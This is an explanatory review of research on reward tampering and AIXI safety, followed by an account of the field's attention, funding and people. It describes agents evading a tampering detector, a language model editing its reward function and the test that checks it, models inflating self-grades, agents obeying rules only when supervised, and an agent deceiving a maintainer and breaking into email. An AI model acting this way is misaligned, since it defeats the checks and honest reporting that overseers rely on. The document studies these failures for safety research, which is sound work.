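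The most instructive result may be that an agent learned to evade a tampering detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. Cohen expected a far more capable agent trained against an alarm to do the same.

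These agents had easy conditions in one respect, because their supervisor was a network trained with access to the true reward. Its ratings were therefore accurate, and nothing the agent did could mislead it. This means the experiment does not test Cohen's worry that a supervisor may approve a harmful plan that looks good. The calculation also fails if tampering raises the rating of only the tampering action. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

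### From flattery to editing the reward

An agent in a simulator finds the blocks by bumping into them, but a language model can read the code that computes its reward and might decide to change it without ever having been rewarded for doing so. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test of this.

The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In both tasks, the cheating did not change how the reward was calculated. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to what they presented as its own training code, including a file that computed its reward. They did not train it in this last setting.

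The model changed the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of those trials, it also altered a test meant to catch the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed the reward function in 100,000 trials, compared with the roughly 137 times expected at the first model's rate.

In the 45 cases, the user had asked only how many training episodes had taken place, and the reward file contained a function that returned −10 whatever the model did. In many transcripts the model treated this as a bug, fixed it and told the user. A researcher who read 25 of the transcripts thought that 14 showed a bad motive, and that 6 were clearly malign and hid the change. In one unusual case, the model set its reward to 15, wrote a long passage of nonsense because any output would now earn 15, and then returned to the question. The rate of deliberate tampering was therefore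 perhaps a quarter to a half of the headline figure, which is still well above zero.

Adding training for harmlessness did not significantly change the rate of reward tampering. Training the model out of flattery cut the rate substantially but did not eliminate the behavior. Anthropic stresses that the setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space for planning.

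The experiment bears on the dispute between Turner and Cohen because no update reinforced editing the reward. The model carried over something it had learned from the earlier tasks, perhaps an interest in reward, as Cohen would expect, or a general readiness to cut corners. The mixed motives in the transcripts do not strongly favour either explanation.

Anthropic researchers later studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process. It learned to cheat, for instance by making a test program exit early so that it seemed to pass. In other settings it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Three measures reduced this wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, making safety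 training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last did not stop the cheating but largely kept it from spreading to other behaviour. Such cheating is close to reward tampering because it interferes with how a task is graded, but the model did not take over the program that trained it.

### Models that grade their own work

A developer can also give the model direct control over its reward process. Some training methods already do this by using a model's judgement of its own answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* states a condition under which this must go wrong and tests it on two small models.

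Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that some action *a<sub>w</sub>* always produces an observed reward of 1, that it is available in every state, and that no honest action *a* has an expected reward above *r*<sub>task</sub>, which is less than 1. An agent that always chooses *a<sub>w</sub>* collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, the most anyone could collect. An honest action earns at most *r*<sub>task</sub> now and the maximum afterwards. The difference is therefore at least

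$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}$$

If honest work can earn at most 0.8, manipulation is worth at least 0.2 more. This result does not depend on the discount factor, so it also applies to an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Myopia protects against tampering that takes time to increase reward, but here the increase is immediate.

In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each did three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In a second, the model graded itself in the same way, but its reward depended on the correct answer. In a third, the model did not grade itself.

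When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 without self-grading. Its grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so roughly 0.37 of the inflation came from the link to reward. Some of the rest may be an artefact of the accuracy measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text and can give a decent summary a low score. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 when grades set the reward and close to zero or negative when they did not. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn the task and the manipulation together.

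The models controlled their reward, which is tampering in the broad sense, but they didn't have to discover how to do it or get around any safeguards. The designers had asked for a number and said they would use it as the reward. Training only had to make high numbers more common, and a policy-gradient update can do that without the model planning anything. The result is good evidence against letting the grades a model gives determine its own reward, but much weaker evidence that a model would seek out a way to control its reward that its designers meant to block.

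### The gridworlds again, with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned DeepMind's grids into text and gave them to language models. They first tested four large models without further training. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards.

The tomato garden is the only world in this set where the agent can falsify its observations. GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 13.3 there but a hidden score of 3.4. GPT-4.1-mini and one version of Qwen3 showed smaller gaps, and another version of Qwen3 showed none. Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as exploitation of the bucket. But by their estimate, a model could have earned up to about 55 by staying under the bucket, so none of the models seems to have settled on tampering as a strategy. The models also did not know what the bucket's square did.

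Missing instructions explain some of the other failures too. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9 with no stated goal and 22 when told to complete laps. A related model that reasons at length before each move scored 48 without a stated goal. This reasoning model also appeared to succeed in the off-switch world, where it rarely avoided interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect.

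Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. These models did badly on both scores before training, so any gap that appeared afterwards came from training. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth on one arrow. Their reward rose to about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0. The untrained reasoning model got a slightly higher reward, 24, by completing laps. The trained models found the exploit first, and the difference in reward was too small to give them much incentive to switch.

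In the supervisor world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. It can take a short cut across a forbidden square, but it loses 30 for doing so if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 whether or not a supervisor is present. An agent that always takes the short cut can therefore average at most 35 in reward, and its hidden score will be 15 lower. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters ended with a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which is consistent with always taking the short cut. The largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. To earn 40, it must have stayed off the forbidden square in most supervised episodes, and the gap of 15 means that it crossed the square in nearly every unsupervised one. It had learned to avoid the square when supervised, which is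 the policy that Baum's analysis of imperfect monitoring favours.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, arguing that a competent model finds a rewarding strategy at once and never tries the safe one. They tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, giving it a longer record of its own moves and rewarding more random choices. None of these fixed the problem. Their explanation fits the boat race but is less convincing for the largest model in the supervisor world. That model takes the long way round when supervised, so it has already found the safe path but has no reason to use it when the supervisor is absent.

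All of this behavior exploits a weak task. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model in the tomato garden, so their experiments do not show whether reinforcement learning would teach a language model to use the bucket.

### A capped reward with a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether tampering is harmless when it can earn only a small, fixed amount. The agents have three internal "needs", loosely modelled on hunger: seeing new views, picking up an object and opening a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The *drive* is the sum of their squares, which is 0.75 at the start, and the agent's internal reward is the amount by which the drive falls.

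Over an episode of *T* steps, with no discounting, the internal rewards add up to

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\cdots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

where *D<sub>t</sub>* is the drive at step *t*. All the intermediate terms cancel, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in this way. Completing the task pays up to 1 on top.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Some agents also had a reset action that set all three needs to zero. Using it is input tampering because it changes the reward function's input. The best plan is to reset once or twice and then complete the task. Metoyer found that this plan earns a discounted return of at least 1.46 in every layout checked. An agent that only tampers earns at most 0.75.

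Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task, but 2 of 80 did when it was available. On a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The agents that failed collected at least 93% of the possible internal reward and little or nothing else.

These agents' choices stayed close to random throughout training, so it would be wrong to say that they had learned to tamper instead of working. Choosing at random among seven actions means pressing reset on about 14% of steps, and the agents pressed it on between 6% and 27%, depending on the settings. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already keeps its needs low by pressing reset now and then, and that the frequent small rewards from doing so drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. He did not test this explanation.

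A small penalty for tampering solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 runs solved the task, compared with 3 at a penalty of 0.01. Metoyer had predicted only 3 at the higher penalty. He recorded his predictions in advance and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. In one setting, 1 of 20 runs solved the task with the tamperable internal reward, compared with 11 with no internal reward and all 20 with the same internal reward but no reset action.

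Some agents without the reset action learned to drop the key and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. In one setting where the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. This is reward hacking without tampering. In the runs Metoyer examined, the other two needs rose to near their maximum, and even the agent's own total internal reward was negative. The behavior did not last in the second task.

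As the theory predicts, the cap left an ideal agent no reason to abandon the task, but the trained agents abandoned it anyway. Turner's point that training may never find the policy with the highest reward is usually reassuring, because that policy might be dangerous. In this experiment, however, that policy was useful, and the agents did not find it. The experiment covers one learning algorithm and two small grid tasks, so a different algorithm might well find the useful policy.

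### Which predictions these experiments test

| Result | Tampering or weak task? | Prediction it bears on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues: both algorithms use the bucket | Tampering with inputs | A reward seeker uses a delusion box once it has found one | Supported |
| Leike and colleagues: the off-policy agent drinks whisky, and an on-policy agent disables interruption | Neither; changes to the agent itself | Agents that account for changes to themselves avoid damage but resist interruption | Supported |
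| Uesato and colleagues: ordinary agents tamper in 78% of episodes | Tampering with the stored reward | A reward maximizer tampers with a reward process within its reach | Supported |
| Uesato and colleagues: approval agents tamper only in passing | Tampering with the stored reward | A myopic agent does not work towards future tampering | Supported, though the type of feedback also changed |
| Uesato and colleagues: decoupled agents tamper in 6% and 12% of episodes | Tampering with the stored reward | Decoupled feedback removes the incentive | Supported for a supervisor that nothing can fool |
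| Uesato and colleagues: an agent learns to evade the detector | Tampering with the stored reward | Training against an alarm teaches evasion | Supported |
| Anthropic: 45 edits to the reward function in 32,768 trials | Tampering with the reward function | A system may come to seek reward by means that training never reinforced | Weakly supported; many edits had innocent motives |
| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*: inflated grades | Tampering through a channel the designers opened | Certain, free manipulation beats honest work at any horizon | Supported |
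| Çağatan and Zhao: the largest model breaks the rule only when unsupervised | Weak task | Training under imperfect monitoring favours conditional obedience | Supported by one model's scores |
| Metoyer: a reset action ruins learning | Tampering with inputs | A capped reward gives no reason to abandon the task | True of the ideal agent, but the trained agents failed anyway |

None of these experiments tests the most alarming prediction, that an agent in control of its reward would secure it against people and every other threat. Testing it would require an agent that can capture its reward, someone who might take the reward back, and enough time and resources to make defence worthwhile. In the grids, episodes lasted at most a few hundred steps and nobody tried to undo the tampering. Agents in the block world could falsify their reward only for the rest of the episode. The closest example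 of defence is the 7 trials in which Anthropic's model altered the test that would have exposed its edit. The model got past an immediate check in those trials, but they provide no evidence about whether it would plan for later ones.

These experiments also leave the central step of the 2022 argument untested. No agent in them is known to have suspected that its reward might depend on the camera and not the box, and then tested this. The simulated agents came upon tampering by chance, and the self-grading models were given the means in their instructions. The language models in the tomato garden could have experimented with the bucket, but their scores do not show whether any of them did so on purpose. An experiment could look for this step directly by giving a capable model two explanations of its reward that have always agreed and an easy way to test which is right, without hinting that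 it should try.

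## How much attention the research received before and after 2022

The central step of the 2022 argument may remain untested because researchers have good reason to think it doesn't matter, or because hardly anyone works on it. If the research lost relevance, there should be evidence that critics refuted one of its premises, or that people who knew it well explained why they stopped relying on it. If it only lost attention, the numbers of papers, researchers and grants should have fallen without anyone refuting its claims.

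The year 2022 is a natural dividing line because Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published their paper a few months before ChatGPT appeared and language models came to dominate the field. Researchers may have left the subject partly for sound reasons and partly through neglect. The two look the same from outside when researchers don't write down their reasons.

### Papers and citations

There is no standard list of papers on AIXI safety, so any count depends on which papers the person counting chooses to include. The count below covers the better-known theoretical papers mainly about whether AIXI or a similarly idealized learner would be safe, or how to make one safer. It uses the date of each paper's first public version.

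| Period | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 3 | The delusion box; Hibbard's model-based utility |
| 2015–2018 | 5 | Death as missing probability; the corrupted reward channel |
| 2019–2022 | 7 | Reward tampering; the boxed myopic agent; the 2022 argument |
| 2023–2026 | 4 | Uncertain imitators; the Golden Handcuffs agent |

The number of papers fell by nearly half after 2022, to four, none of them from 2023. But with numbers this small, two or three papers more or less would change the trend. A looser rule that admitted *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Marklund and colleagues' work on fixed objectives would raise the count after 2022 to six, though it would also add papers to the earlier periods.

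The subject depended on very few people. Hutter is an author of 15 of the 19 papers, and either Everitt or Cohen is an author of 13 of those 15. In a group that small, a dip in the count may only mean that somebody finished a doctorate or changed jobs.

Cohen's output looks more uneven in ML Anthology, an automatic index of machine learning papers by author. It lists two of Cohen's papers from 2020, two from 2022 and two from 2025, with none from the years between. One of the 2022 papers is about an unrelated statistical method. The index also omits the 2022 paper on reward, which appeared in *AI Magazine*, and dates some of the others a year after their first versions. Publication delays and missing entries therefore account for much of the apparent gap.

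Even if the output of AIXI research had held steady, its share of AI safety research would have shrunk as the field grew. A review of technical AI safety in 2025 sorted the year's work into dozens of research agendas, and none of the nine under "theory" was devoted to AIXI. It listed Cohen under "behavior alignment theory", with 10 papers and an estimated 1 to 10 full-time researchers. Sparse coding, a technique for finding what a neural network represents internally, had 44 papers and an estimated 50 to 100 researchers.

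The same review lists 11 papers and 20 to 70 researchers for the safety of reinforcement learning, which includes work on agents that exploit badly specified tasks. So a fair number of people were studying how reward affects an agent, even if few of them approached the question through AIXI. The figures are rough, since the compilers say they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

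Citations are even harder to interpret. By April 2026, the journal version of the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues had 50 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, or about 11 a year since its publication in November 2021. The total doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell after 2022, or how many citations came from machine learning and how many from philosophy. The split between fields matters here because the paper appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal.

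Scopus also misses much of the discussion, because AI safety researchers often argue in preprints and forum posts. It counts a paper that mentions reward tampering once in its introduction the same as one that extends a theorem, so fifty citations show that the paper had academic readers, but not that anybody built on it.

### Where the authors went

Several early authors went to work for AI companies. Shane Legg had studied AIXI before he co-founded DeepMind. By April 2025, Legg, Everitt and Victoria Krakovna were all at Google DeepMind and had co-written *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Their co-authors included Alex Turner and Neel Nanda, who worked with Cohen and Hutter on the imitator that asks for help. Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter*, while remaining an honorary professor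 at the Australian National University.

People who worry about reward tampering have an obvious reason to work at the companies that train the most capable agents, so these moves don't mean that the researchers changed their minds. But the moves probably left fewer people working on the theory. Everitt, for example, is an author of six of the papers in the table but of none since 2019.

Cohen continued to work on the subject. LawZero, an AI safety organization founded by the researcher Yoshua Bengio, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. According to his LawZero profile, he mostly looks for agent designs that violate the assumptions of the 2022 argument, "with some success".

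After 2022, Cohen also began working with two of the most prominent people in AI, although fewer papers on this kind of research were appearing than in the four years before. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, joined him and Hutter on the paper about uncertain imitators. Bengio also worked with Cohen on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which ML Anthology lists under 2025.

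### Press and policy

Cohen and his co-authors tried to reach a wider public in 2022. They wrote an article for The Conversation, and Cohen gave a long interview to the podcast Hear This Idea. The University of Oxford also published an account of the paper, which compared the agent to a heroin addict whose habit does not impair their thinking. At the end, Cohen asked whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody ever deploys such agents, and what oversight this would require. He suggested acting early, while there was still "plenty of time".

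These pieces are weak evidence of how much outside interest there was, because the authors wrote one and their university wrote another. Only the interview required someone else to decide the argument deserved an audience.

The argument reached policy debate more directly in 2024, when *Science* published "Regulating advanced artificial agents" by Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell. They mainly proposed that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term. These agents are close to the class that the 2022 argument covers.

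Publication in *Science* is good evidence that the argument still received attention after 2022. It is much weaker evidence of influence on policy, because the lead author of the theory was also an author of the proposal. A statute or official standard that adopted the proposal would be stronger evidence of that influence.

### Considered rejections

If the research lost relevance around 2022 because someone considered its argument and rejected it, Turner's 2022 essay is the best candidate for that rejection. Turner knew the argument, gave reasons to think it does not describe trained networks, and persuaded many people. But Turner disputes only which systems the result covers, and has since become somewhat less confident that real systems fall outside it.

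Another group of critics works on *agent foundations*, the attempt to say precisely what an agent is and how it should reason about a world that contains it. According to Wyeth, these researchers often use AIXI as an example of what to avoid, largely because AIXI is not part of its environment. The objection is serious, but it cannot explain a change in 2022, because Ring and Orseau were already placing an agent's code inside its environment in 2011.

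The UK AI Security Institute, which now funds AIXI research, raises a more practical objection. In its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, the institute asks for safety proofs that cover agents able to run on the largest computers, not just idealized stand-ins like the Solomonoff predictor built into AIXI. One problem on the agenda is to find a prior that still favours simple hypotheses but makes optimal planning computationally manageable.

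AIXI Labs thinks this requirement is too strict. Its founders say they would study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees if anyone had them for sufficiently general environments. But AI has advanced mostly by applying learned shortcuts to problems that are intractable in the worst case, and they think a theory restricted to provably efficient methods would have to replace deep learning altogether. They also argue that textbook reinforcement learning misses the central difficulty of teaching an agent to avoid traps, because it assumes that agents can recover from every mistake.

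The institute's complaint is reasonable, since a guarantee about an agent that nobody can run gives a developer nothing to check. But a guarantee about an efficient algorithm that no developer uses would have the same problem. Neither approach has yet produced a theorem about a system like today's language-model agents.

Some people object that the research could lead to discoveries that make dangerous agents easier to build. After the launch of AIXI Labs, one reader asked how the founders would handle such discoveries. A team member conceded that the worry has some basis, and mentioned Q Labs, a startup that wants to create AIXI. But the team member added that engineers usually build a capability before theorists can explain it, and that only useless alignment research carries no such risk.

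### The case for neglect

Wyeth thinks that so few people work on AIXI more because of neglect than rejection. As a doctoral student, he wrote that people in AI safety mention AIXI all the time but mostly make informal claims about its behaviour, some of them wrong. In his experience, they often dismiss it with a link to an informal discussion of its flaws. He also published a long list of open problems. Because so few people worked on AIXI, he had little fear of competition and asked only that anyone who took up a problem let him know.

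In a 2026 essay, Wyeth wrote that he could not think of any good criticisms of AIXI from machine learning researchers. He suspects that those who have no use for it are mostly uninterested or have never heard of it. A reader who shares his enthusiasm replied that people who think in terms of AIXI are "a tiny minority" even among the more mathematical alignment researchers, and called this a shame.

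Wyeth admits that his career gives him a reason to judge the theory favourably. Researchers also rarely publish their reasons for ignoring something, so the shortage of written criticism he describes is about as consistent with machine learning researchers having considered the theory and dismissed it as with their not knowing it. His remarks about agent foundations are stronger evidence, because he can point to specific objections that he considers exaggerated.

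The founders of AIXI Labs say that universities have largely abandoned *algorithmic information theory* in recent decades. This field, which supplies AIXI's prior, studies information through the lengths of computer programs. The founders suspect that its abandonment is why academic theories of learning explain so little about modern neural networks. If they are right about the timing, the decline began long before 2022, so language models cannot have caused it.

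Some academic interest in the subject remains. In *AIT&ML Community Hub*, a message to the field's mailing list in July 2025, Hutter (2025) announced a two-day symposium at Imperial College London and a new website for researchers interested in AIXI. The message has 32 views, which suggests a very small community, though some subscribers may have read it by email.

The next meeting took place at Oxford in July 2026. According to *Third Symposium on AIT and ML AI Safety Applications*, the series had so far attracted mostly academics, and the organizers added a focus on AI safety for this one. They invited work on how goals generalize as well as on AIXI.

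Some people outside safety research also stayed interested in the mathematics behind AIXI. Wyeth mentions Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has recommended algorithmic information theory as a way to understand why neural networks generalize. People could find the theory useful for explaining prediction without asking what an ideal reward maximizer would do, so interest in it could continue while AIXI safety was neglected.

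### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs is the clearest sign of a revival. It describes itself in a job advertisement as a small nonprofit in London with a core team of three. Wyeth is its executive director, Hutter its research director and Ebtekar its founding research scientist. At its launch in July 2026, it also had two research fellows, Gabriel Leuenberger and Yegon Kim, and was working with two fellows from the PIBBSS programme, Mikhail Mironov and Damini Kusum.

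The founders have three plans, each for a different possible future. If aligning a superintelligence is extremely hard, they expect ordinary science to show this eventually, and they want to show it sooner to make a solid case for a pause. They would do this by developing a theory that explains how present systems learn, accounts for the risk of losing control of them, and makes surprising predictions that experiments confirm. They say their role is research, not direct advocacy, and that they will also publish findings that weaken the case for a pause.

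This plan carries an obvious risk of bias, since the organization expects its research to strengthen the case for danger. The founders' partial answer is that a rational person cannot expect new evidence to move their own estimate of the risk in a predictable direction, but can expect research to make existing dangers clearer to other scientists who have not yet seen the reasons for them. This answer holds only if the founders' present estimate is about right.

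If alignment turns out to be easier and there is somewhat more time, the founders hope to turn Cohen's cautious agents into methods that AI companies will use. They think even methods that fall short would be useful, because researchers could attack them and learn how more sophisticated failures happen. Over a longer period, they want to continue the basic research on intelligence and correction that MIRI used to do, but publish it openly. In 2018, MIRI stopped publishing much of its work by default, partly for fear of speeding up AI development. The founders think AI will probably arrive too soon for their publications to have that effect.

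Wyeth is moving away from curiosity-driven theory. He has become more convinced that superintelligence may arrive soon, partly because his earlier beliefs about the limits of language models led to poor predictions. The job advertisement reflects the same change, offering £120,000 to £160,000 a year for a scientist to run experiments that test language-model agents for deception, power-seeking and other behaviour that the theory predicts. The new employee would help build this side of the organization "essentially from scratch", so most of the work linking AIXI to real systems is still only planned.

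AIXI Labs names the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as its institutional funders. Wyeth also receives support from the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving. The launch announcement gives no amounts, but according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million for 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, chosen from more than 800 applications. With no other costs, the average grant would pay three people £140,000 each, the middle of the advertised salary range, for a little over a year. AIXI Labs may have received much more or much less than the average.

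Only about one in thirteen applications succeeded, and expert reviewers assessed the final proposals, so an award reflects more than a sponsor's enthusiasm. It does not mean that the reviewers accept the theory. The programme deliberately funded many fields, including economics and cognitive science. AISTOF also contributes to the Alignment Project, so the two awards are not entirely independent endorsements. Further funding is not assured, because the institute had announced another round for the summer but now says on its programme page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

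### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, public lectures in Toronto, on the risk from systems that learn to please their graders. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

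Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, connects this warning with how developers train models. Training rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people, and as models become more complex they are learning to game the grading. This is called reward hacking, and AIXI researchers have studied it in its most extreme form.

Christiano's example, however, came from a real system. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. It then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent deceived people to complete its task, but Field does not describe it changing how anyone calculated its reward. The incident is therefore closer to the break-in at Hugging Face than to an agent holding a sheet of paper in front of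 a camera.

In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution. The designs of Cohen and his colleagues are meant for that later stage, when Christiano expects better graders to no longer be enough.

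AIXI does not appear in Field's account, and the warning appears to have arisen independently, from experience with trained models and the people who grade them. But Christiano knew of the theory, having debated the boxed myopic agent with Cohen in 2019.
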